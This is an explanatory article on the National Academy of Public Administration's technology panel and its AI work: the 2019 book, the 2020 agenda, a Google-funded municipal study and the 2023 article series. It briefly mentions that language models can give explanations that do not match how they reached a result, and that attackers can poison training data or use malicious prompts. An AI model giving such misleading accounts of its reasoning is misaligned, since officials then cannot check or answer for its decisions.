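# The National Academy of Public Administration's Standing Panel on Technology Leadership and its work on AI

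## Who sits on the panel and how it works

The Standing Panel on Technology Leadership is a volunteer group within the National Academy of Public Administration (the Academy), a nonprofit organisation in Washington, D.C., that advises governments on management. The Academy elects Fellows for their contributions to public administration, and any Fellow may join the panel. Its members discuss how public bodies at every level choose, run and oversee technology, and since 2018 they have spent a good part of their time on artificial intelligence (AI). The panel holds public meetings online, publishes articles and sets up working groups, but it has no power over any agency.

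The Academy was founded in 1967, and Congress chartered it in 1984. It is separate from the similarly named National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, but the two have occasionally worked on the same project. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Congress required the Department of Energy to hire both for a series of reports on reforming the country's nuclear security enterprise.

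### The Academy's money and its Fellows

The Academy earns most of its income from studies it does under contract. It took in $8.9 million in fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Congressional Report* (2024). Contracts brought in 76% of that, or about $6.8 million, investments 16%, contributions and Fellows' dues 7%, and conferences and other sources 1%. The Academy spent $6.9 million, of which 66% went to funded studies, 29% to administration and 5% to fundraising. The report's financial summary does not list the standing panels separately.

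The federal government is the Academy's main customer. The Academy completed thirteen studies that year, six of them for federal agencies and two because Congress had ordered them. One of those two, required by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, reviewed a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation. The other five included work for a Maryland county, work for a foundation and a study of election administration that the Academy started itself. The Academy sees its reliance on contracts as a limitation, so it is raising a $5 million endowment, meant to yield at least $250,000 a year, to take up urgent questions without "the constraints of project-specific grants". Standing panels already have some of that freedom because their members choose their own subjects and volunteer their time.

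The Academy has more than 1,000 Fellows, including former cabinet officers, members of Congress, governors, mayors, scholars, business executives and career administrators. According to the Academy's *Fellows Primer*, current Fellows nominate candidates each spring, a nominating committee decides which names go on the ballot, and the whole fellowship votes. A candidate needs 35% of the vote to be elected. New Fellows pay dues of $500 a year and work largely without pay.

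The Board of Directors can steer this process towards particular skills. For the 2026 class, the Board gave priority to people with knowledge of AI integration or one of four other fields, including climate adaptation and state and local leadership, and each nominee needed two seconders (McGuffey, *Fellow Nominations Are Open*, 2026). David Gragan, who sits on the technology panel's steering committee, also served on that year's nominating committee (National Academy of Public Administration, *2026 Call for Fellow Nominations*, 2026). The Board approved a class of 64 on 25 September 2026.

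### Standing panels and study panels

The Academy uses the word "panel" for two different bodies, and how much readers can rely on a piece of its work depends on which one produced it.

A standing panel is a continuing group of Fellows who meet voluntarily to discuss one subject. The Academy has six, covering executive organisation and management, international affairs, the intergovernmental system, the public service, social equity and technology leadership. At a typical meeting, an invited guest gives a talk and an informal discussion follows. Nobody commissions the work, and a standing panel can run for decades.

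A study panel, which the primer calls a "project panel", disbands when its one study ends. A government agency usually pays for the study, though foundations, companies and associations sometimes do. The Academy recruits a small group of Fellows, adds outside experts where it needs them, and names a Fellow as chair. Professional staff do the research and drafting. The panel approves the work plan, meets four or five times over about a year, reviews the drafts and takes responsibility for the final report. The chair may have to defend the findings before Congress. Serving on a study panel is the only work for which the Academy typically pays Fellows. The chair receives $600 a meeting and each member $400.

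The National Academy of Public Administration and ICF's *Federal Leaders Digital Insight Study* (2015) shows the procedure at work on a technology subject. ICF is a consulting company, and it was the Academy's partner in the study, which asked senior federal civil servants how well their agencies were adopting digital tools. Five Fellows made up the panel:

- Dan Chenok, the chair, who directed the IBM Center for The Business of Government and had once run the information policy branch at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB)
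- Parris Glendening, a former governor of Maryland
- Bev Godwin, a former director at the General Services Administration
- Jeffrey Neal, a senior vice president at ICF and former personnel chief of the Department of Homeland Security
- Sally Selden, a professor of management at Lynchburg College

The panel guided the drafting of an online questionnaire of about 50 questions and approved the final version. The study team then drew 10,000 names at random from a directory of federal leaders, generally at grade GS-13 and above. ICF ran the survey from 28 August to 26 September 2014 and tabulated the replies. The panel met four times between October and December to develop findings and recommendations from the results. Although 93% of respondents embraced technology at work, about 65% could not say whether their agency had a documented digital strategy under way, and only 15% thought their agency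 gave staff new tools as fast as private companies did. The panel recommended that every agency write a digital strategy and include it in its five-year plan.

Only 510 of the 8,967 people who received the survey completed it, a response rate of 5.7%. The stated margin of error, plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, covers random sampling error but not the possibility that people who answer an online survey about digital technology like the technology more than people who ignore one. ICF checked for such a bias by comparing early and late respondents and found no difference, but late respondents are an imperfect substitute for the 94% who never replied. Neal, one of the panel's five members, was also an executive of the company that was collecting and processing the data, although the panel exists to give independent direction.

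Even so, a reader can trace who directed the study, how they gathered evidence and who is responsible for the conclusions. An article or webcast from a standing panel has no such record, and its authority depends on who wrote it or spoke.

### The panel's mission and rules

The technology panel covers trends in technology leadership, management and governance at all levels of government, and looks for practices that help senior executives judge technology better. The panel's own page, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Technology Leadership*, argues that understanding technology is now part of every leader's job rather than the responsibility of one department. In 2018 the panel's formal mission was to "pursue" technology initiatives that would improve government performance. By fiscal 2024 it was to "evaluate" them, which suggests a more detached role, although most of the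 panel's output has remained discussion and commentary.

The panel has a charter, as its sister panels do. Its rules are probably similar to those in two of the sister charters, which set out Board policy and word several clauses for standing panels in general, though the details may differ. Under the charter in the Academy's *Standing Panel on Social Equity in Governance*, a panel is open to every Fellow and keeps a mailing list instead of a membership roll. People who are not Fellows may take part in public meetings. The full panel meets at least quarterly. Each year its leaders send the Board a plan, and afterwards they send the Academy's president a written report. The plan must help the country with at least one of the Academy's Grand Challenges, twelve problems in public administration announced in 2019.

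Under the same charter, a panel may not speak for the Academy, commit its money or hold funds of its own. It needs the president's approval before it raises money for a particular purpose or releases any written product to the public. If these rules also apply to the technology panel, the president has approved its publications, but they are not statements of the Academy's position.

### Chairs and steering committee

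Alan Shark and Theresa Pardo co-chair the panel. Shark spent years as executive director of the Public Technology Institute, which serves local government technology officials and co-sponsored two of the panel's webinars in fiscal 2018. Pardo studies digital government at the University at Albany.

The Academy's page for the panel gives no founding date. The earliest panel activity in the 2018 annual report is a session on technology trends at the Academy's November 2017 meeting, so the panel existed by then. Shark signed an article as sole chair in March 2018, the same month the Academy's *Standing Panel News* reported a new working group on AI and robotics. Pardo became co-chair between then and fiscal 2024, since the Academy's report to Congress for that year names both. A notice for a March 2022 meeting still uses the singular "Chair", which weakly suggests that Pardo became co-chair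 later in that period.

Shark has led or co-led the technology panel for more than eight years, which is long by the Academy's standards. Under the social equity panel's charter, a chair serves two years, may renew once, and may take a third term only in extraordinary circumstances, for a maximum of six years. The technology panel's charter may set other terms, or the Board may have restarted the count when it adopted the present rules. No change of leadership has come to light since the middle of 2026. The National Academy of Public Administration (2025) announced the 2026 chairs of all six panels in November 2025, and the technology panel's page, which runs to an event on 21 May 2026, lists Shark and Pardo. The news items the Academy posted up to 21 October 2026 include two that direct readers to earlier meetings of the panel, but none that announces a new chair. Terms under the social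 equity charter begin on 1 January, so any handover would most naturally happen then.

The panel has no membership roll, so its steering committee is the best guide to who runs it. The 2026 list has thirteen names, including both co-chairs. That is more than the five to nine members the Board has set for steering committees, according to the charter in the Academy's *Standing Panel on The Public Service*. The limit seems to be loosely applied, since the public service panel's committee had fifteen members and the social equity panel's charter provides for thirteen.

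By background the members fall roughly as follows, though several have worked in more than one field:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Federal government | Maria Roat, a former deputy federal chief information officer; Ed DeSeve, a former senior OMB official |
| State and local government | Lee Feldman, a city manager; David Gragan, a public procurement official; Barry Van Lare, who worked for the National Governors Association |
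| Associations and nonprofits | Alan Shark; Doug Robinson, executive director of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers; Sunne McPeak of the California Emerging Technology Fund; Barbara Dyer, formerly of the Hitachi Foundation |
| Universities | Theresa Pardo; Jim Hendler, a computer scientist; Elaine Lu; Wendy Chen |

The panel's members have bought technology, managed it or studied its management. Hendler is the only academic computer scientist, and nobody comes from a company that develops leading AI models, a civil liberties group or a public employees' union. The panel is therefore probably strong on procurement, data, staffing and the daily problems of a chief information officer, but it probably relies on invited guests for technical testing of AI systems and for the views of people affected by automated decisions. About half of its members built their careers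 in state and local government or in organisations that serve it, whereas the Academy's paying clients are mostly federal. That gives the panel a natural audience in state and local governments, but it also means that many members have their strongest connections outside the agencies that commission formal studies.

### The yearly calendar

The panel aims to provide at least four topical webcasts a year and to work with other standing panels where their subjects overlap. For fiscal 2024, the Academy lists four sessions: one on AI leadership in November 2023, a planning meeting in February, one on election technology in June and one on AI governance in July. The panel met its minimum if the planning meeting counts, and easily exceeded it if the eight-part series its members helped make with the publisher GovExec is included. For calendar 2025, the Academy again lists four sessions, the first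 of them a planning meeting.

These planning meetings take place around Valentine's Day and are open to anyone who registers. The first under the present name, "For the Love of Tech", was a facilitated discussion on 14 February 2024 to set the panel's agenda. On 12 February 2025 the panel held an "open mic", a 90-minute brainstorming session that began with a short review of its recent activities. The practice slightly predates the name, since participants at a February 2023 meeting were asked whether their issue was "on the list" for the year.

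For the third annual session, on 11 February 2026, the Academy's *Standing Panel on Technology Leadership* notice changed the title to "For the Love (or Fear) of Tech" and offered five topics: AI accountability, AI and workforce readiness, data governance and classification, cybersecurity oversight, and national AI policy, including whether federal rules should override those of states and cities. The topics seem to be suggestions rather than a fixed agenda, since the panel's session that May was about human agency, people's real ability to choose and act, which was not one of the five.

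### What the panel can and cannot do

Within these rules the panel can convene people, publish under its members' names and offer advice. Officials sometimes ask for its input. In fiscal 2018 the panel briefed a delegation from Ukraine on why technology projects fail, and in fiscal 2024 a co-chair represented the Academy at a White House briefing on public service. Neither event required anyone to act, and agencies do not have to respond to the panel's recommendations. The panel also cannot turn its own work into a formal Academy study.

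A standing panel can start its own research. For example, the social equity panel started a project on the effects of recent executive orders and other actions on diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the Academy's *Project Description*. The Academy's formal studies, however, typically have a study panel that is responsible for the final report, and a sponsor usually pays for them.

A volunteer paper can still influence federal management. In January 2018, Fellows on the executive organisation panel released a white paper on the health of government organisations that grew out of conversations with OMB staff. By the Academy's account, OMB drew on it for a main initiative in the President's Management Agenda, the White House's plan for running the executive branch. In 2023, OMB asked the Academy to update the paper, and a new study team delivered the update in September 2024 as a guide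 for agency leaders.

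## The 2019 book and the Academy's formal studies of AI

In early 2018 the Academy's Board asked its standing panels to develop activities for the public, and the technology panel formed an AI working group in response, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *AI and Its Impact on Public Administration*. Fellows and some outside experts met on 6 March 2018 to plan the group's work. Shark's *Tackling AI and Robotics at NAPA* (2018) lists the subjects that interested them, including accountability for algorithm-based decisions, how to tell good data from bad, how to prepare government staff, and what AI might do to democracy. By the spring the members had formed three teams, on the future of work, ethics, and the public administration curriculum.

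Shark's article also records what AI meant to a public manager in 2018. His examples were Siri, Alexa and a voice-controlled television remote. He expected machine learning and robotics together to replace repetitive jobs. He dated the field back "at least 25 years", although researchers had been working on neural networks since the 1950s.

### The book and its chapter on work

The Academy released *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Public Administration* at a forum on 18 April 2019. Lynne Parker, then assistant director for AI at the White House science office, gave the keynote, as the National Academy of Public Administration (2019) announced that day. The book presents the findings of the panel's AI working group, as GovCIO Media reported in *Exploring Impacts of AI on Public Administration*. The book opens with President Trump's executive order of February 2019 on American leadership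 in AI and then has one chapter from each team.

Karen Shrum of the consulting firm Ernst & Young and Lisa Gordon, head of Atlanta Habitat for Humanity, wrote the chapter on work. They covered the jobs AI might destroy and create, and advised managers to define AI's role in their organisation and plan for people and machines to work together.

That advice has held up better than the assumptions about automation behind the 2018 discussions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), by the National Academies, a separate scientific body, describes the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a major turning point. Generative AI can draft text and write code, so it affects jobs that few people in 2018 would have called repetitive. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Bringing AI to Main Street* (2025), a report for Google, cites several experiments from 2023.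 In one, more than 400 college-educated professionals did writing tasks 37% faster with AI. In another, 5,179 customer support agents resolved 14% more problems an hour, with a gain of 34% for novices and almost none for the most experienced. These experiments tested AI that assisted a person, so they are a poor guide to newer AI agents that carry out whole tasks.

### The ethics chapter

Priscilla Regan, a professor at George Mason University, and Karl Maschino, the chief administrative officer of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), wrote the ethics chapter. They start from public administrators' duty to the public to explain their decisions, supervise the people and tools that produce them, and answer for any that are wrong. They argue that an AI system does not show clearly how it reached its conclusion, so the official cannot give reasons or check whether the system weighed the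 right facts, and responsibility becomes hard to assign. Regan and Maschino apply this to forecasts of forest fires as well as to decisions about benefits, because an administrator has to answer for both.

Their slides in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Public Administration* (2019) treat the contract as the critical step. Before it uses a system, the agency should settle who owns the information the system creates, and it should document its analysis of the risks. The slides then give administrators questions under five headings:

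- Privacy: What personal information does the system use, where does it come from and how reliable is it? Would people find this use reasonable or "creepy"? Do inferences from outside data fit the agency's usual way of reaching decisions?
- Anonymity: How likely is it that someone could re-identify a person in the data? Which fields should the agency delete, and how often should it audit the output? What would it lose by leaving out data that could identify people?
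- Discrimination: How can the agency test for unfair treatment before launch, and how often should it audit afterwards? Whose expertise does it need? What should it tell the people affected, and how can they complain?
- Autonomy: Does a message offer people options or lead them to a choice that someone has already made for them? When does it reach them, how easily can it sway them, and would staff have sent it without AI?
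- Surveillance: Does the monitoring fit the agency's past practice? Are the databases accurate and relevant, what does the agency gain, and would the people it watches consider the monitoring legitimate?

To see how the questions apply, suppose a county buys a system to decide who gets help with winter heating bills. The vendor trains it on the county's past decisions and on a commercial credit file, and the system then approves or rejects each application.

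The privacy questions reveal a problem with the credit file. It still lists a former housemate at one applicant's address, so the system counts his wages as hers and puts her over the income limit. Inferring income from the credit file also departs from the county's procedure, since caseworkers had only ever looked at payslips.

To test for discrimination, the county runs the system on 1,000 old applications from households that it knows were eligible. Of these, 800 were in English and 200 in Spanish. The system rejects 80 of the English applications and 60 of the Spanish ones. Every rejection is a mistake, so the error rate is 10% for English speakers and 30% for Spanish speakers. The vendor could truthfully advertise 86% overall accuracy, and a county that asked only for that figure would miss the gap.

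Redress depends on explanation. If the county can tell the woman only that she scored 41 out of 100, she won't know to point out that her housemate moved out. Suppose the system also sends rejected applicants a text message offering a payment plan, without mentioning that they can appeal. That message would raise a concern under the autonomy questions, because it steers people away from their right to appeal.

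Anonymity is a harder problem. If the county shares its data with a university, deleting the names will not hide the only 93-year-old in a village who uses an oxygen machine. Deleting ages and health details would protect her, but then the researchers could not check how well the system treats frail people.

The main strength of the list is that a county can do all of this work before it signs a contract. However, the county must still make the hardest decisions itself, including how large a gap in error rates is too large and who has the authority to switch the system off.

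The claim about opacity is also too broad. A program that rejects every household above a published income limit is easy to explain, and GAO counts such rule-based software as the first of three "waves" of AI. The argument applies best to systems that learn their own patterns from data. Today's language models complicate it further, because an official who asks "can I explain this result?" may get a convincing explanation written by the model that does not match the calculation behind the result.

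Real systems have since come close to the invented one. The Academy's report for Google lists a generative AI tool in California that checks eligibility documents for health insurance. The tool verified 84% of them, up from 28–30%. In Wisconsin, an AI claims adjudicator trained on four million earlier claims handled tens of thousands more and left the claims it rejected to human staff. According to the report's summary of cases, the Wisconsin system passed repeated audits, but the summary doesn't mention whether the auditors compared error rates between groups, which Regan and Maschino would have wanted to know.

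### Teaching AI to public managers

Shark wrote the third chapter with Anders Shropshire, a student at the University of Wisconsin. They argued that AI had made it urgent for schools of public administration to act on a subject they had long discussed, the place of information technology in the curriculum. The Academy also surveyed public affairs schools and master's programmes about their teaching of AI topics, and Shark presented the survey at the forum along with a course module in six units:

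1. A brief introduction to AI
2. Existing and possible uses in public administration
3. Ethical issues, including bias, transparency and privacy
4. IT infrastructure and the changing nature of the civil service
5. How a public agency can carry out a successful AI project
6. A research project, done alone or in a group

The module is sensible for its time, and its fifth unit includes something that a general course on technology and society would probably omit. Shark's slides also included a joking list of the advantages of robots, which never call in sick, never complain and do not join unions "(yet!)".

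In the National Academy of Public Administration's *Thoughts from Our Fellows* (2021), Shark wrote that academic institutions seemed unable to meet the need for training, and urged governments to develop their own and seek competitive bids for it. In the same collection, James Hendler wanted leaders to educate themselves and their staff first, with help from universities and other neutral bodies, because vendors could otherwise sell them products that were not AI. More recently, Schwoerer and Luna-Reyes proposed an AI literacy framework with five dimensions in *Preparing the Next Generation of AI-Savvy Public Affairs Professionals*, and argued that schools still need a better understanding of AI. Shark has also expanded his own list of topics in a new book that, according to The Business of Government (2026), covers auditing AI, the risks of AI agents in local government, and the job of chief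 AI officer.

### The Grand Challenge and the 2020 agenda

In November 2019, seven months after the forum, the Academy made "Make Government AI Ready" one of its twelve Grand Challenges. *Managing Technological Changes* (2021), an Academy staff working paper, attributes the list to a year of research under a steering committee drawn from across the field. The paper does not mention the technology panel. By November 2019 the panel had been working on AI for twenty months and may well have influenced the choice, but the only recorded link is the shared subject.

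The agenda paper that followed is much more closely connected to the panel. Before the 2020 election, the Academy formed groups of Fellows to advise whichever administration took office in 2021, and the AI group released *Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda for 2021* in August 2020. Shark chaired the group and wrote the paper with Erik Bergrud, Kaye Husbands Fealing, James Hendler, Theresa Pardo and Doug Robinson, according to the Academy's announcement, *Election 2020* by Shark, Bergrud and colleagues (2020). Shark was also chairing the technology panel at the time, and he, Pardo, Hendler and Robinson all sit on its steering committee today. However, the Academy credits the paper to the election working group, so the paper is connected to the panel only through the people involved in both.

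The full text is in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Protecting and Advancing Democracy* (2020), which collects the election papers. Its recommendations fall under five themes:

| Theme | What the working group recommended |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Create one recognised federal body that focuses on AI's long-range social, cultural and political effects and gives guidance to government and industry; use existing investments, such as the National Science Foundation's AI institutes, to produce guidance and connect research to policy |
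| Ethics and bias | Commit the whole federal government to ethical principles; work with the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, on ethics training; require agencies to apply ethical frameworks like the Defense Department's; impose a moratorium on facial recognition and research how to eliminate racial bias |
| Partnerships | Set up a mechanism across agencies and levels of government to write an AI strategy, covering shared governance practices, AI for cybersecurity, federal programme money for state and local adoption, and workforce gaps, with support for a scholarship bill |
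| Research | Open more federal data to the public; raise investment in unclassified AI research by at least 50%; protect individual privacy; remove biases from programming |
| Workforce | Fund AI skills in the federal workforce and the training of faculty, researchers and graduate students; draw on AI researchers from many disciplines; study national workforce needs; encourage multidisciplinary teams |

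The working group's best-supported argument was for partnerships. The group cited a survey in which 72% of state chief information officers said they had no policy on the responsible use of AI, and 27% called a lack of staff skills a significant barrier.

Other items are too vague to carry out as written. The call for 50% more research money has no dollar baseline. According to the paper's appendix, the National Science Foundation was spending about $500 million a year on AI, and the 2021 budget request would raise this to $868 million. That proposed increase of 74% already exceeded the target for that agency. The instruction to "remove biases" also does not address how agencies should choose between incompatible conceptions of fairness, a question the paper raises earlier.

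The moratorium on facial recognition was the only recommendation that asked government to stop using a technology. In 2020 Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a faulty facial recognition match. The University of Virginia School of Data Science's *How AI is reshaping local government and raising ethical dilemmas* uses the case to show the danger of opaque systems without accountability. The working group did not specify which agencies the moratorium should cover or what would end it. The trade news site MeriTalk omitted the moratorium from its report on the paper, as did Shark from his own summary that December, Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence in Government and the Presidential Transition*, and the Academy from its summary a year later. These summaries were short and omitted other details as well, but readers who relied on them would have thought the agenda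 milder than it was.

Shark's December article also overstated AI's role in developing the new COVID-19 vaccines. It credited them to AI that had analysed "the DNA of the virus", but the virus has an RNA genome, and the vaccines relied mainly on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and vaccine technology.

The evidence that the agenda influenced federal policy is weak. The 2021 staff paper lists two federal actions that "follow the recommendations" of the working group: an executive order of December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government, and a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee that the Commerce Department set up in September 2021. Both actions came after the working group's paper and resemble parts of it, but nothing in the staff paper shows that officials used the earlier one. The committee advises the White House, which falls short of the single authoritative body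 the Fellows had wanted. Two of the three staff authors, Joe Mitchell and James Higgins, had also supported the 2020 group, so they were partly assessing their own project.

### The study for Google

Google commissioned the Academy's formal study of AI and city economies. The Academy's project overview, *Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Municipal Economies*, describes a twelve-month project that began with case studies, followed by a policy white paper and a readiness framework for local governments, and then public events. The overview does not give the study's price. The National Academy of Public Administration (2025) released the final report on 15 September 2025.

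Five Fellows formed an Expert Advisory Group to oversee the work, much as a study panel would:

- Lisa Benjamin, of Atlanta Habitat for Humanity
- Marcelo Giugale, a former World Bank director
- Nick Hart, president of the Data Foundation
- Chris Morrill, head of the Government Finance Officers Association
- Costis Toregas, a cybersecurity researcher at George Washington University

None of them is on the technology panel's steering committee. The overview traces the study to the Grand Challenge and does not mention the panel. The only Fellows' group with a documented connection to the study is the Academy's Local Government Working Group. Nancy Augustine, the project director, briefed that group in June 2025, according to the National Academy of Public Administration (2025).

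Lisa Benjamin appears to be the Lisa Gordon who co-wrote the 2019 book's chapter on work. Atlanta Habitat (2017) announced that its president, Lisa Y. Gordon, had joined the 2016 class of Fellows, and the National Academy of Public Administration's *Lisa Benjamin* lists a Lisa Y. Benjamin as joining in the same year. Higgins, who supported the 2020 working group, also worked on the Google study. The study is therefore connected to the panel through one probable contributor to the book, one member of staff and a shared subject, a much weaker connection than the agenda paper's.

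The study team reported a wide range of national forecasts. One estimated that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth by 2034, while a more cautious one estimated that it would raise the level of GDP by only 0.93% to 1.56% in total over a decade. The team could not turn either into a figure for a city because AI has no industry code of its own, nobody collects standard local data on its use, and the usual regional models assume that businesses keep producing things in the same way. The report therefore offers a method for preparing, in which local leaders map their assets, consult residents and businesses, and then build up broadband, training, open data and guidance in short cycles, revising the plan as feedback comes in.

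The report gives fifteen case examples instead of local estimates. A Chicago meat supplier with 21 employees adopted software that transcribes orders left by voicemail and email. Its accuracy rose from 75% to between 80% and 90% as staff corrected it, and the time they spent reviewing messages fell from as much as two hours to 20 minutes. This result is believable and has a clear mechanism. The example of a Honolulu resort is less convincing. The report credits AI tools with a 40% rise in sales, and attributes the resort's $725 million sale to the tools and a renovation in 2020–21. Without a similar resort for comparison, nobody can separate the effect of a chatbot from that of new rooms or of tourists returning after the pandemic. Nearly all the cases are successes, so they show what AI can do for an organisation but not how often it does.

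The headline of Route Fifty's *Municipalities that prepare for AI reap greater benefits, report finds* (2025) is firmer than the study's findings. The study team wrote that communities that invest early are "more likely to benefit", and acknowledged that the economic effects of preparing are not yet fully understood.

Google's role also calls for some caution, because the company sells cloud computing and AI tools and the report encourages cities to make sure they have access to both. Text boxes describe Google's $1 billion programme for AI education and its purchases of renewable energy in Virginia, and the summary of cases links to Google's pages for several examples. In *Bringing AI to Main Street*, Blockwood, the Academy's president, and Jadotte, a Google Cloud vice president, presented the findings jointly. The Academy named its sponsor on the cover, though, and the report includes pessimistic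 forecasts and a plain account of what the models cannot do. The sponsorship gives more reason to doubt the choice of examples than to doubt the economic analysis.

The report addresses the 2019 ethics questions only briefly. It warns about biased systems, recommends human oversight and praises the ethics policy of Tempe, Arizona. Its self-assessment checklist for local leaders covers privacy policies, power supply, training and grants for businesses, but has no item on testing a system for discrimination or on giving people a way to appeal.

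## The 2023 Call to Action and the series that followed

On 4 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the panel held a 75-minute meeting on whether generative AI should take a "time out". In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had published an open letter calling on developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Generative AI and Time for a Time Out?* (2023) lists four speakers: James Hendler; David Bray of the Stimson Center, a research organisation; Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation; and Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the foundation's Center for Data Innovation. The Academy posted a recording and the chat, but no written conclusion.

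Thirteen days later, six people published a statement based partly on that discussion, the National Academy of Public Administration's *A Call to Action* (2023). Shark and Pardo signed it as the panel's co-chairs. The others were Bray; Alan Balutis, managing partner of The CIO Collective; Dan Chenok of the IBM Center for The Business of Government; and Jerry Mechling, who had taught information management at Harvard's Kennedy School. They did not ask for a pause. Instead they made three demands:

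- Stop treating new technologies as "just" technology problems, because they also require changes in organisations and in society.
- Do not leave AI to technologists alone. Bring in other disciplines from inside and outside government.
- Combine the business habit of getting there fast with the public sector's need to get there safely.

The signatories mainly argued that AI affects every function of government at every level, so executives, legislators, companies, universities, nonprofits and the public should all help decide how to use it. They were right about responsibility. A data scientist can measure a gap in error rates, but someone who answers to voters should decide whether it is acceptable. Their only specific request to readers was to join a mailing list, and they did not explain who should make which decision or what an agency should do when speed and safety conflict.

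### Computing power and the jobs forecast

The signatories supported their sense of urgency with a calculation. If computers double in cost-effectiveness every two years, they improve by a factor of about a million (2^20) from 1970 to 2010 and about 1.07 billion (2^30) from 1970 to 2030. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2030 figure assumes that the doubling never slows.

The forecast about work does not follow from the calculation. The Call to Action predicted, without a source, that up to half of current jobs would change enough by 2030 to require new skills. In an article that the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) republished that July, Mechling wrote that AI might push as many as 47% of workers out of their current jobs, which is very different from requiring them to learn new skills. By September, in another article for the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023),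 he was writing that up to half of all job holders would need to "find new work" by 2030, and he credited Oxford University, McKinsey and others.

The 47% probably comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated the share of American jobs at high risk of automation. They judged what machines might become able to do, and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs by 2030.

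Mechling's figures also show why computing power is a poor guide to economic change. On his assumptions, computers improved about 33 million-fold between 1970 and 2020, yet he put productivity growth in that period at 1.3% a year, down from 2.25% in the previous half-century. His other statistics need checking before reuse. In July he wrote that chief executives' pay rose from 25 to 390 times the average worker's between 1970 and 2020, but in September he wrote that it rose from 20 to 260 times. The September article was also published with "x%/year" in place of the productivity figure.

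### Regulation and decisions

The most practical article in the series is *How Can AI Improve The Regulatory Process?* (Chenok and Huth, 2023). Virginia Huth, an official at the General Services Administration, was overseeing the modernisation of the federal rulemaking system but wrote in a personal capacity. She and Chenok note that agencies have to review public comments for substance, and that one environmental rulemaking in 2020 drew more than 1.1 million of them. They suggest that AI could group comments by theme and flag probable fakes, while a person always reviews the analysis and can trace each point in a summary back to the original comment. They also want agencies to publish rules in machine-readable form, and to try AI on reviews of existing rules before using it to develop new ones.

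Chenok and Huth point out that the law requires agencies to base rules on evidence and sound reasoning, not on a vote. A hundred thousand copies of a form letter should therefore count for less than one comment that finds a mistake in the agency's risk estimate. But their safeguard, in which a reviewer traces the software's summary back to its sources, could miss that comment. If the software files it under "opposes the rule because of cost", the reviewer will find every statement in the summary accurate and never learn of the mistake. It would be safer to let software remove the duplicates and have staff read the distinctive comments that remain.

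Pardo and Bray (2023), in *Decision-Making and AI in Public Service*, divide public decisions into three types. The imaginary county that used AI to award help with heating bills would face all of them:

| Type of decision | Example | What Pardo and Bray recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained by law and policy | Does this household qualify for help? | Compare staff working alone with staff using AI |
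| Open-ended | How much of the budget should go to insulation instead? | Measure speed, cost and public participation without AI, then add AI and measure again |
| Complex, with no agreed goal | How should the county reduce fuel poverty? | Run pilots, and teach officials and the public what AI can and cannot do |

The best advice in the series is to measure existing performance first. The county's system wrongly rejected 14% of eligible households. That was an improvement if caseworkers had been wrongly rejecting 20%, but it nearly tripled the error rate if they had been wrongly rejecting 5%. The county cannot know which unless it measured the caseworkers' error rate beforehand. It also needs test cases with known correct answers, since a system that only matches caseworkers' decisions will repeat their errors.

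Pardo and Bray add that officials must understand how much autonomy they are giving an AI system and be able to challenge its data and recommendations. This matters more for today's AI agents, which may take many steps before anyone sees a result.

### Workers, services and security

In his article on the workforce, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) published in August, Shark begins by complaining that people talk more about needing an AI-ready workforce than about how to create one. He recommends training that ranges from a short online course to full certification, and wants universities to teach AI across the curriculum, including in public administration and the humanities. He then lists ten skills for everyone else, among them data literacy, creativity and the critical thinking to check what AI produces. The list is reasonable, but it has no order of priority,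 budget or timetable, so it only partly explains how to create that workforce.

Shark and Brenda Bannan, an education professor at George Mason University, also wrote about AI in schools. Shark and Bannan (2023) compare ChatGPT with the pocket calculator, which engineering professors once weren't sure they should allow in exams. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a student with a calculator still has to set up the problem, while a chatbot can set it up, solve it and write the explanation.

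The National Academy of Public Administration's *AI Services to Citizens in 2023 and Beyond* (2023) introduced the article on public services, the substance of which appears to be in a text that Bray posted on LinkedIn. Bray expected AI to help answer city information lines, match people with jobs and training, and check applications before a person approved them. In the longer term, he foresaw self-driving emergency vehicles and "digital twins", computer models on which officials could try out a policy. He recommended presidential-level AI projects that span several departments, research into how false data and malicious prompts can disrupt AI, and public review boards to examine the data that agencies use. The boards are a good idea, but they should also examine results, because in the heating example the gap between English and Spanish speakers appeared only in the system's decisions.

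Bobbie Stempfley, a vice president at Dell and former Department of Homeland Security official, wrote about cybersecurity in *Preparing for an AI Future*. Stempfley (2023) expected AI to help defenders write safer software, detect risky behaviour by staff and sort through large volumes of security data. Attackers could use the same advances to choose targets and write more convincing phishing emails. AI systems also create new weaknesses, because an attacker can corrupt their training data, feed them malicious prompts or steal the model itself. Stempfley wanted developers to build security in from the start, government and industry to write guidelines together, and someone to help organisations that lack money or skilled staff. Many small towns are in this position, and they can buy an AI service much more easily than they can hire a security team.

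### Trust, communication and bias

Alexis Bonnell, then chief information officer and director of the Digital Capabilities Directorate at the US Air Force, argues in *Navigating the Paradox* (2023) that regulating AI cannot replace the work of rebuilding public trust in government. Her best suggestion is that agencies consulting the public online should also publish who disagrees with a policy and why. She is less convincing when she writes that people are even more opaque "black boxes" than AI. Officials may not fully understand their own minds, but they can give reasons for a decision, and an appeal body can question them.

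Bonnell also proposes designing AI to show users views contrary to their own. In a government service, this raises the autonomy question from the 2019 book, because the agency would choose which opinions people see.

Mechling's September article, on redesigning governance, was broader. He believed digital technology had raised productivity but done almost nothing for fairness or trust, and he wanted government to return to its early role of funding new technology and setting standards. His proposals included public ratings of services, which he called "Yelp on steroids", and a larger part for citizens in judging budgets. Each could be a separate project, and he did not say which should come first.

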